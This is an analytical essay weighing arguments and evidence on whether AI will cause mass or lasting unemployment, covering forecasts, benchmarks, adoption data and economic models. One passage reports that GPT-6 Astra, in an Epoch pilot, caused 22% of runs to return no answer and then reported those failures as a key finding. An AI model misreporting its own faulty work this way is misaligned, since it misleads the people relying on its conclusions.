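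Amodei also answers four objections. He accepts that many companies will be slow to adopt AI. He says this is why he predicted the loss of only half the jobs over as long as five years, even though he expects AI to be able to do most or all jobs much sooner. He thinks slow adoption will only delay the losses, because startups will help older firms adopt AI or take their customers. He answers the hope that people will move into physical work by saying that machines already do much of it and that AI will speed up robotics. He is less sure about jobs that benefit from a human touch, but doubts there are enough of them for nearly everyone. Finally, he says comparative advantage may leave people with very low wages if AI is thousands of times more productive than they are.

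Amodei's reply about physical work is his weakest. Better software alone does not produce millions of robots, and electricians work in houses whose layouts vary from builder to builder. He partly concedes this by adding that a disruption confined to office work would still be unprecedented.

### What he has said since

On 5 May 2026, in the same week as George's essay, Amodei appeared with JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". He had used the same figure in January to describe a stage that comes before machines take over almost everything, so the remark was less of a change in his story than Lichtenberg (2026) suggests in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. At the event, Amodei also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies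 and that straining an economy more than usual could cause a "big disruption".

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there is a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and that this may be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. He added in a footnote that the pace of AI may overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. He also wrote that he expects AI to create new economic opportunities, and denied trying to be a "prophet of doom".

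Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, is calmer. He wrote in July that AI had not materially raised American unemployment and that he did not expect AI to make it "noticeably higher a year from now". He attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database, and complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their mistakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, argues that these findings undercut Amodei's description of AI as a general substitute for labor. They show that AI is not one yet, but Amodei had already written in January that it was probably not displacing jobs at that point. McCrory's forecast does leave much less time for Amodei's prediction to come true. If the forecast holds until July 2027, unemployment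 would have to rise from about 4% to at least 10% in less than three years to reach Amodei's figure.

### Korinek and Susskind on who does the new work

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, makes a more theoretical version of the argument. In the *New York Times* discussion *What if labor becomes unnecessary* (Autor, Korinek and Sarin, 2026), he said that labor has been the scarcest input to production for two centuries, and that this scarcity pushed wages far above their preindustrial level. He claims that labor could become "optional" if AGI ends that scarcity. New jobs would still emerge, he said, but "the machines will learn them faster and do them more cheaply".

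In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) distinguish three worries that people often conflate. Technology might lower wages even as output grows. Machines might become perfect substitutes for people, so a firm with enough machines could produce anything without workers. And labor might become "economically redundant", which they define as when the machines that replace human labor cost less than a person needs to live on.

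They base the third worry on a ceiling on wages, since nobody will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour. Software that costs $60 for the same output doesn't threaten her. If the price falls to $10, she can't charge more than $10, and if she needs $12 an hour to live, she can't survive by translating. Even a hundredfold increase in demand for translation wouldn't raise that ceiling. She can still move to other work that machines do less cheaply, as workers have done for centuries, so the argument applies to the whole economy only when machines can cheaply do everything she could do.

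This is a good answer to the charge that pessimists must believe in a fixed amount of work, but it is also a strong assumption. Korinek and Juelfs wrote in 2022 that AI was "clearly nowhere near" able to do all human work. AI has improved a lot since, but their argument still requires it to do manual and social work at low cost. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, says he expects automation to help wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse. If that is right, years of healthy wages would be little evidence about whether the threshold is coming, which also makes his view hard to test in advance.

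The British economist Daniel Susskind reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that machines will do everything. Tawil quotes his warning that "there might not be enough demand to provide employment for everyone who wants it". Susskind is referring to demand for people's work. In his book *A World Without Work* (2020), he accepts that technological progress increases the total amount of work, but says it is a mistake to assume that people will be best placed to do the extra work. He calls this mistake the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy".

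Susskind also distinguishes two kinds of technological unemployment. In frictional unemployment, jobs exist but people cannot take them because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place or do not want that kind of work. In structural unemployment, there are too few jobs. A laid-off paralegal who could earn a living as a care worker three states away is frictionally unemployed. Better training or cheaper housing might help her, but not if AI and robots were doing the care work too.

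### The Sanders report and other popular versions

In an October 2025 report, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate's health, education and labor committee gave the largest estimate, warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Their method was also the worst. They had ChatGPT go through government descriptions of occupations and estimate how many jobs in each would disappear. It estimated losses of 89% for fast food and counter workers and 40% for registered nurses.

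ChatGPT has no special knowledge of what employers will do in 2035, and a different prompt could easily produce a different total. The estimate of a hundred million, about three-fifths of all the jobs in the country, also treats AI exposure as job loss and doesn't subtract new jobs. George's criticism is fair here, because anyone who reads the number as a forecast of how many people will be out of work is committing the lump-of-labor fallacy.

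Other popular versions of the argument are harder to fault for ignoring new work. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* reasons that most people will be unemployed because AI can probably do their work better and more cheaply. That step alone ignores any new work. But the article also says that AGI threatens jobs in every part of the labor market, and if that includes the new jobs, the conclusion is much easier to defend. Axios warned that AI could wipe out "tens of millions of jobs" very quickly, then acknowledged that earlier technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed and that AI might do the same.

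### A severe transition or permanent unemployment

Rapid job losses can cause a crisis even if enough new work eventually appears. In the following table, which uses invented numbers, AI eliminates 12 million jobs in total. The rows differ in how fast the jobs disappear and how many people find new work each year.

| Scenario | Jobs lost | People finding new work | Peak number out of work | Time until everyone has work |
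|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow losses | 3 million a year for 4 years | 2 million a year | 4 million | 6 years |
| Fast losses | 6 million a year for 2 years | 2 million a year | 8 million | 6 years |
| Fast losses, AI takes half the new work | 6 million a year for 2 years | 1 million a year | 10 million | 12 years |
| Fast losses, AI takes all the new work | 6 million a year for 2 years | None | 12 million | Never |

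The first two economies create the same number of new jobs and recover at the same time, but at the worst point twice as many people are out of work in the second. Only the last row contradicts George's claim, though most people in the third economy would hardly be reassured by that.

Amodei's 2025 forecast didn't specify how long the unemployment would last and is compatible with a recovery. In his January essay, he is most confident about the short-term shock, which he expects to be "unprecedented in size", though he allows that the labor market may eventually adapt. He also writes that AI will eventually be able to do everything, and by June he was treating lasting job loss as a real possibility. Korinek claims the change would be permanent if AGI arrives. Susskind describes both temporary and permanent disruption. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary whom Tawil also lists among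 the alarmed, called mass unemployment a "potential crisis on the horizon", which could mean either.

Whether the disruption is temporary or permanent affects what a government should do. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework released in June, recommends temporary support for a temporary shock and permanent measures for an "enduring restructuring". It warns that some measures suited to the first could make the second worse by tying people's income more tightly to employment. The company plans for three levels of unemployment (about 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks) and says retraining and job matching may fail to restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for labor. Unemployment of 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, would be terrible, but the United States reached that rate in October 2009 and later recovered. Even if Amodei is right, the bottom of his range is therefore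 not evidence for a permanent underclass.

Stable employment today does not rule out either outcome. *No humans need apply*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that companies first add AI to their existing procedures and have people check its output, and that the big job losses come later, when companies redesign the work. That is plausible, but unless someone says when the losses should arrive, it can be used to explain away any lack of evidence. Amodei's prediction is easier to test because it includes a date and a number.

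### What economists and AI specialists expect

Most specialists who have answered surveys are less pessimistic. Tawil cites a recent survey in which academic economists, on average, expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 without producing "dramatically different economic outcomes". Lichtenberg adds that the economists acknowledged that disruption could be severe if AI advances faster than expected. Their average forecast does not contradict Korinek, who describes what would happen if AGI succeeds, but it suggests that few of them would plan around that scenario this decade.

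AI experts are divided. The Pew Research Center asked 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 US adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. In results published in April 2025, 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. Pew surveyed both groups between August and October 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so the experts may have become more worried since. The question also didn't distinguish between a small decline in jobs and a collapse.

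Forecasts of full automation depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view of when human labor would become optional.

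## The case that change will be gradual

Many people who expect AI to change work profoundly think the change will take decades. Tawil calls them the "patient". The best-known statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". If they are right, George can dismiss a sudden collapse in employment, but the new industries he looks forward to will also arrive slowly.

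### What "normal" means

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said AI was on the scale of the industrial revolution. He complained that people take his word "normal" to mean mundane. He means that AI will spread through the economy as electricity did. Scientists discovered the principles, engineers turned them into products, and then people and organizations had to learn to use the products and rearrange their work around them. Laboratory breakthroughs do little to shorten the later stages.

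In the talk, Narayanan first argued that this framework describes AI's effects correctly unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own progress by building better AI systems. He then argued that even recursive self-improvement would not put everyone out of work, because no laboratory milestone could do that suddenly. Finally, he said that the jobs of the future will be radically different and that people will have to adapt a great deal. The exception for recursive self-improvement makes his first argument hard to refute. The second is much riskier, because it commits him to slow change in the workplace however good the models become.

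He also addressed the "permanent underclass," granting that rushing to get rich may make sense for someone who thinks AI will soon replace every skill. But he said that anyone who expects AI to amplify what people can do should spend these years building skills that complement it. He warned that people who chase wealth and turn out to be wrong may miss the best time in history to build those skills. However, a person who builds skills that AI then replaces will have lost years of saving.

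### Capability, reliability and adoption

Tawil groups the reasons for expecting slow change into three gaps. One is the capability gap, the difference between what models can do and what jobs require. Models often struggle with long, complicated projects and situations unlike their training data. Ilya Sutskever, one of the main architects of ChatGPT, has said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Models also do not learn on the job as people do. A new bookkeeper who hears once that a client always pays late will remember it, but a correction from a user does not change the model itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this will keep AI from acquiring the unwritten knowledge that many jobs depend on.

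Narayanan and Kapoor call a system reliable if it behaves consistently, copes with small changes, fails in predictable ways and stays within safety limits. They found that OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 were far more capable than those from a year and a half earlier, but not much more reliable. Small error rates matter in long jobs. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and nobody catches its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step job without error only about 61% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). This calculation is too pessimistic for work like programming, where an agent can catch some of its own mistakes by running the code.

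Checking the output also takes up much of the time AI saves. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report. AI drafts it almost instantly, but the analyst needs 40 minutes to check each draft and has to rewrite one in five from scratch. The average report then takes 52 minutes, a saving of only 13%. A faster model would not help, but drafts that people could trust after a five-minute check would save most of the hour.

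The adoption gap would remain even with a much better model. Companies keep their data in dozens of old, incompatible programs. Nobody has settled who is liable when AI makes an expensive mistake, and licensing rules restrict what it may do in medicine, law and finance. Factories took more than forty years to reorganize around electricity, and Tawil expects companies to need years or even decades to redesign their work around AI.

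Tawil notes that even many people who expect gradual change agree with George that occupations such as customer service will shrink, and expect a considerable decline within fifteen years.

### Acemoglu expects no boom either

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, disagrees with George about the benefits. Tawil quotes him as writing that "neither the economic theory nor the data support" forecasts of extraordinary productivity gains soon.

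Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He counts about 20% of tasks, weighted by value, as exposed to AI, and assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14.4%, total factor productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%, over the decade.

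His inputs predate AI agents and are probably too low now. But doubling both the share of tasks and the saving would still yield only about 2.6% in ten years. The formula's bigger weakness as an answer to George is that it counts savings on existing tasks but leaves out new products, which George expects to create much of the new work.

If Acemoglu is right, AI will do too little to cause mass unemployment. It will also give customers little extra money to spend, so George's mechanism will create few jobs. Narayanan agrees with Acemoglu about the near future but expects AI to eventually amplify human potential greatly.

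Executives expect larger productivity gains from AI than Acemoglu does. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over three years. That is about twice Acemoglu's figure in less than a third of the time, though he measures productivity differently. But nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had had no impact on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

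### How well AI does professional work

The capability gap is the easiest of the three to test, and OpenAI's GDPval is one attempt. The company's economists chose 44 occupations from those that account for the largest share of American GDP and identified the tasks that take up the most time in each. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. GPT-5.4 scored 83% against professionals in March 2026. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so that score probably understates what AI can do now.

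AI does far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the combined value of the 240 projects at $144,000, or an average of $600 each. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total work at more than 6,000 hours, or an average of at least 25 hours per project. An agent has to do the whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the standard is work that a paying client would accept. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

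| AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best system when the index launched in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Cowork | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The 2.5% figure that Fortune has cited and the 4.17% that Tawil gives as of March 2026 are both out of date. The best score rose more than sixfold in eight months, which makes it hard to believe that AI will stay poor at long projects for another decade. Still, Fable 5 failed to match the professional on about 84% of the projects.

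The large difference between the two tests comes partly from the length of the work and partly from the type of work. A model that writes a good legal memo may be unable to produce a usable architectural drawing or a finished animation.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the models on the points it would check in an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

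Hong and colleagues stress that "a 65% score is still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or sent back every such piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. This is worse than an ordinary bug because someone who read only the conclusion would have learned something false.

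In a new round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved the problem.

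### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long those people would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

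METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* can be written as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the task length at which the chance is 50% and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Employers usually want a success rate higher than 50%. If β is 1, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of less than 7 hours.

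The best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization.

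Statisticians have questioned the exact numbers more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

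A computer can check the answers to METR's tasks, which is a bigger problem for anyone using the horizons to predict what will happen to jobs. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding success, which is much easier when a program can tell whether the model succeeded.

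Data from inside the AI companies also suggests that change will be gradual. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running OpenAI's models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data to estimate the length of tasks its agents can complete 80% of the time. His ratios imply tasks that take a human about 12 minutes, compared with about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that, for comparable models, projections from METR's chart give a task length 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

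Critics told Naam that some tasks people give agents may be impossible. That would lower the internal figures unfairly, since an employee would fail at those tasks too. Even so, agents at OpenAI seem to have succeeded at about half of the tasks that take about three hours and only 80% of those that take 12 minutes. The length of a real task predicts whether AI can do it less well than one would expect from METR's chart.

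### Why winning at tasks does not replace an employee

Tests of AI on work tasks leave out much of what employees do. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such tests, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They concluded that even high scores would not show that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

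A test of financial analysis might consist of making a forecast from last year's accounts. At work, a financial analyst might first have to discover that the sales figures are wrong because two departments count returns differently. She also has to decide whether her manager needs a forecast at all and, if so, defend it in a meeting. Tawil points out that a manager may want an analyst who can explain the assumptions even when AI could build the financial model. An AI that forecasts better than she does would replace perhaps one day of her work each week.

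This protects an individual job better than it protects the number of jobs. If AI takes over one day of work a week from each of five analysts, four could do all the remaining work, and the company might not replace the next one who leaves. That depends on how much more analysis the company wants, the question of elasticity that George's argument raises.

### Results that count against the gradual view

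Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March the best estimate had already risen from about 5 hours to about 12, although the new estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then. AI has improved very quickly this year, but a specialist who extrapolated the existing trend in January was fairly accurate.

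Recursive self-improvement, the exception that Narayanan allows, also looks less remote. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR thinks AI's contribution probably accounts for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's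 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

These results are strong evidence against the capability gap lasting another ten years. The Remote Labor Index scores add to that evidence because they come from messy freelance work rather than programming puzzles. But none of these results has so far refuted Narayanan's second argument, because it concerns what happens after a model is released.

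### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has the best official figures on AI adoption. It sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers about once every twelve weeks. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and the figure was about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, so figures from then on are not comparable with earlier ones.

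On the broader question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows AI use rising from 17.3% of American businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. If use kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach half of businesses in about three years. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from the bureau's October release that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Because large firms employ so many people, the share of workers whose employer uses AI must be well above a quarter.

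Other sources give higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. But the data come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, and its customers are not a cross-section of American business. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in the four countries they studied use AI, but the firms' executives used it themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

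A yes-or-no question about AI use cannot distinguish a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu from an insurer that has handed its claims department over to AI. AI has reached many businesses within four years of ChatGPT's release, faster than "decades" might suggest, but most of them have hardly reorganized around it. Narayanan's framework predicts this pattern. But past experience may be a poor guide to how long the pattern will last, because AI agents can already do some of the reorganizing, such as writing the software that connects a company's old databases, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. AI agents still cannot decide who pays when a claim goes wrong or persuade a regulator to change the licensing rules.

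## Does unlimited demand guarantee work for people?

Slow adoption would give workers time to adjust, but George's central argument does not depend on it. He thinks there will be work however fast AI improves, because people will always want more than they have.

George cites John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would work about 15 hours a week within a century. George says Keynes was right that machines would save labor but wrong about the result, because people found new ways to fill their time. This is good evidence that wants keep growing, but weaker evidence that people will still have work as AI improves, because nearly everything new that people have wanted since 1930 has taken human work to produce.

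### How the fallacy got its name

The British economist David Schloss named the fallacy in 1891, in an article about why workers disliked piecework, which pays by the item. He described a man who made washers for bolts and felt guilty about working fast because he thought he was taking work from someone else. Schloss called this belief the theory of the "Lump of Labour". His target was narrower than George's, since he was complaining about workers who deliberately held back their output so that the work would go around.

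Economists later made the same charge against campaigns for shorter hours. If a factory cuts its week from 48 hours to 40, a campaigner might expect it to hire one extra worker for every five it already has. Critics replied that the factory's costs could rise and its sales fall, so total hours of work would not stay the same. France's move to a 35-hour week around 2000 drew this criticism too.

Economists point out that immigrants also spend their wages, which creates work for others. When about 125,000 Cubans left for Florida in 1980, Miami's labor force grew by roughly 7% within months. The economist David Card found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers there, although George Borjas later disputed this finding for men who had not finished high school.

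The Canadian writer Tom Walker objects that economists have often made the accusation without showing that anyone held the belief. In *Why Economists Dislike a Lump of Labor* (2007), he traced the accusation to a 1780 pamphlet in which a Lancashire magistrate defended cotton machinery. Walker pointed out that supporters of shorter hours had other arguments. In 1909, for example, the economist Sydney Chapman argued that tired workers produce less and that competition keeps the working day too long, and neither argument assumes that the amount of work is fixed.

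Walker's criticism also applies to much of George's essay. The Sanders report did treat every automated job as a permanent loss, but Amodei and Susskind both say explicitly that the amount of work can grow, so refuting the fallacy that it is fixed does not answer them.

### From more demand to more jobs

George's argument leaves out a step. The amount of human work in an economy is its output multiplied by the human hours that each unit of output takes:

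human hours = output × human hours per unit

Unlimited wants mean that output can keep growing, but they do not determine how many hours of human work each unit takes. If output grows tenfold while the human hours per unit fall by 95%, total human hours fall by half.

So unlimited demand creates work for people only if some of the production still needs them, or if they cost less than the machines that could do it. At least one of these conditions has held in nearly every industry until now, because machines had the limits Amodei describes. George attributes the continued need for workers to human wants, but it has depended just as much on those limits.

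### Where new tasks come from

The standard model of automation includes the step that George leaves out. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, divide production into tasks and ask which ones people do. When machines take over tasks, a "displacement effect" reduces demand for workers. When an industry develops new tasks that people do better than machines, a "reinstatement effect" increases it. Higher productivity also increases demand for workers by raising total output.

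NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* illustrates the model with a shirt company whose tasks include design, knitting, accounting and sales. Suppose the company adds $100 million of value a year and pays 60% of it to workers. It then automates its accounting and part of its design, which cuts the workers' share to 48%. Even if the company grows by 10%, its payroll falls from $60 million to $52.8 million. It would have to grow by 25% for the payroll to recover. But if it also starts selling custom-fitted shirts and hires fitters, the workers' share might rise to 56%, bringing the payroll to $61.6 million.

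This supports George's view that new kinds of work can make up for automation. But new tasks do not automatically appear as fast as old ones disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before 2019 partly because displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened.

The model also defines new tasks as ones in which people have an advantage, and George's opponents doubt that this will hold with AI. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old abilities. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models. It didn't exist a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that could already do all of this could do it as soon as the job existed.

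### When technology raises average pay

The best theoretical support for George comes from *Robot Arithmetic*, a 2017 paper by Caselli and Manning, two economists at the London School of Economics. They find that under fairly ordinary conditions, new technology can't harm workers as a whole. Average real wages rise as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Even without that condition, at least one type of worker must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, every type gains.

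Their reasoning is simple when the economy makes only one good. Whatever output is left after paying for materials and capital goes to workers:

total wages = output − materials − cost of capital

Suppose output minus the cost of materials is 100. The economy uses 200 of capital, which costs 15% a year in interest and wear, so 30 goes to capital and 70 to workers. A new technology raises output to 110 with the same inputs. If capital still costs 15%, workers get the whole gain and their wages rise to 80.

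The result depends on capital still costing 15%. If owners of capital could now demand 22%, they would receive 44, and wages would fall to 66. Caselli and Manning assume a constant interest rate and acknowledge that a rising one could lower real wages. They also assume competitive markets in which doubling all inputs doubles output. Wages could fall if technology let companies charge higher markups, or if production depended on something else in fixed supply, such as a rare mineral that robots need. In the version they published in 2019, they say more cautiously that new technology is "unlikely" to lower the wages of all workers.

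Their model is also of very little use for studying unemployment, because they assume everyone will work for any wage above zero. They accept that most workers could lose even while the average rises, and that there could be no demand for some types of worker. They suggest taxing the winners to compensate the losers. So the paper supports George's prediction that labor becomes more valuable, but only on average.

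Other models give gloomier results because they make different assumptions about how people save. In Sachs, Benzell and colleagues' *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, better robots raise output for a while but reduce demand for labor. Workers who earn less also save less, so the economy ends up with less capital, and wages and consumption can fall in the long run.

### As machines approach every task

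Korinek and Suh study what happens when machines can do nearly everything. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them and assume that machines become able to do steadily more demanding ones. Wages in their model depend on a race between automation, which leaves fewer tasks that only people can do, and investment in capital, which makes people more productive at the tasks they still have.

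They derive an exact condition for when labor stays scarce. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and count capital in units that each do as much of a task as one worker. Labor is scarce as long as

capital per worker > Φ / (1 − Φ)

If machines can do 80% of tasks, the economy needs more than 4 units of capital per worker to keep wages above the cost of using a machine. It needs more than 19 at 95% and more than 99 at 99%, and at 100% no amount is enough. When capital falls short, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can use. Some of them have to do work that machines also do, where they earn only what a machine would cost, and competition pulls everyone else's pay down to the same level.

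| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
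| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In this model, faster automation can help workers up to a point. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values and a long tail of human tasks, wages grow fastest in the long run if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9% a year. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages collapse because investment cannot keep up. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, but by the same mechanism George could be right about every technology so far and wrong about a much faster one.

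The collapse can also come with little warning. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks. When machines can do about 83%, wages start to fall, and they drop by about 85%.

Korinek and Suh do not contradict Caselli and Manning, because the interest rate in their AGI scenarios is far from constant. Their parameter values imply that the return on capital, after depreciation, rises from about 6% a year to 40%. The wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5, while the economy grows by 18% a year. Demand in this economy is practically unlimited, and everyone who wants a job has one. George would be right about unemployment but badly wrong about the value of labor.

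### What comparative advantage guarantees

Optimists often reply by citing comparative advantage. *What will remain for people to do* explains that even if machines were more productive at every task, they would not necessarily take over all of them once wages and prices across the economy had adjusted.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 legal memos or teach 2 lessons in an hour, while a person can write 1 memo or teach 2 lessons. The AI is far better at memos and equally good at teaching. But in the time it takes to teach one lesson, the AI could write 50 memos and the person only half of one. It therefore makes sense for the person to teach, because each hour she teaches frees the AI to write 100 more memos.

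How much she earns depends on what that hour of machine time is worth. If AI systems are scarce and memos sell for $1 each, that hour is worth $100, and a school that needs more lessons would pay her up to $100 an hour rather than use an AI. If instead anyone can run another copy of the AI for $2 an hour, companies will add copies until competition pushes the price of a memo down to 2 cents.

| | AI systems are scarce | Anyone can run a copy for $2 an hour |
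|---|---|---|
| Memos the AI gives up to teach one lesson | 50 | 50 |
| Memos the person gives up to teach one lesson | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Price of a memo | $1 | $0.02 |
| Value of an hour of the AI's time | $100 | $2 |
| Most that anyone will pay the teacher per hour | $100 | $2 |

Her comparative advantage in teaching over writing memos is the same in both columns, but it does not guarantee her a living. The wage ceiling that Korinek and Juelfs describe keeps her pay near $2 an hour.

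Low pay would also lead to unemployment in practice. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so an employer could not legally hire her at $2. If Congress abolished the minimum wage, she might still turn down the job because the pay would not cover her bus fare.

A commenter on *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a reply to David Oks, raises a good objection to this example: the things people buy would become cheaper too, so whether people end up poorer depends on whether prices or wages fall faster. The table supports this, since an hour of teaching buys 100 memos in either column. A person who wanted only memos and lessons would be no poorer on $2 an hour than on $100.

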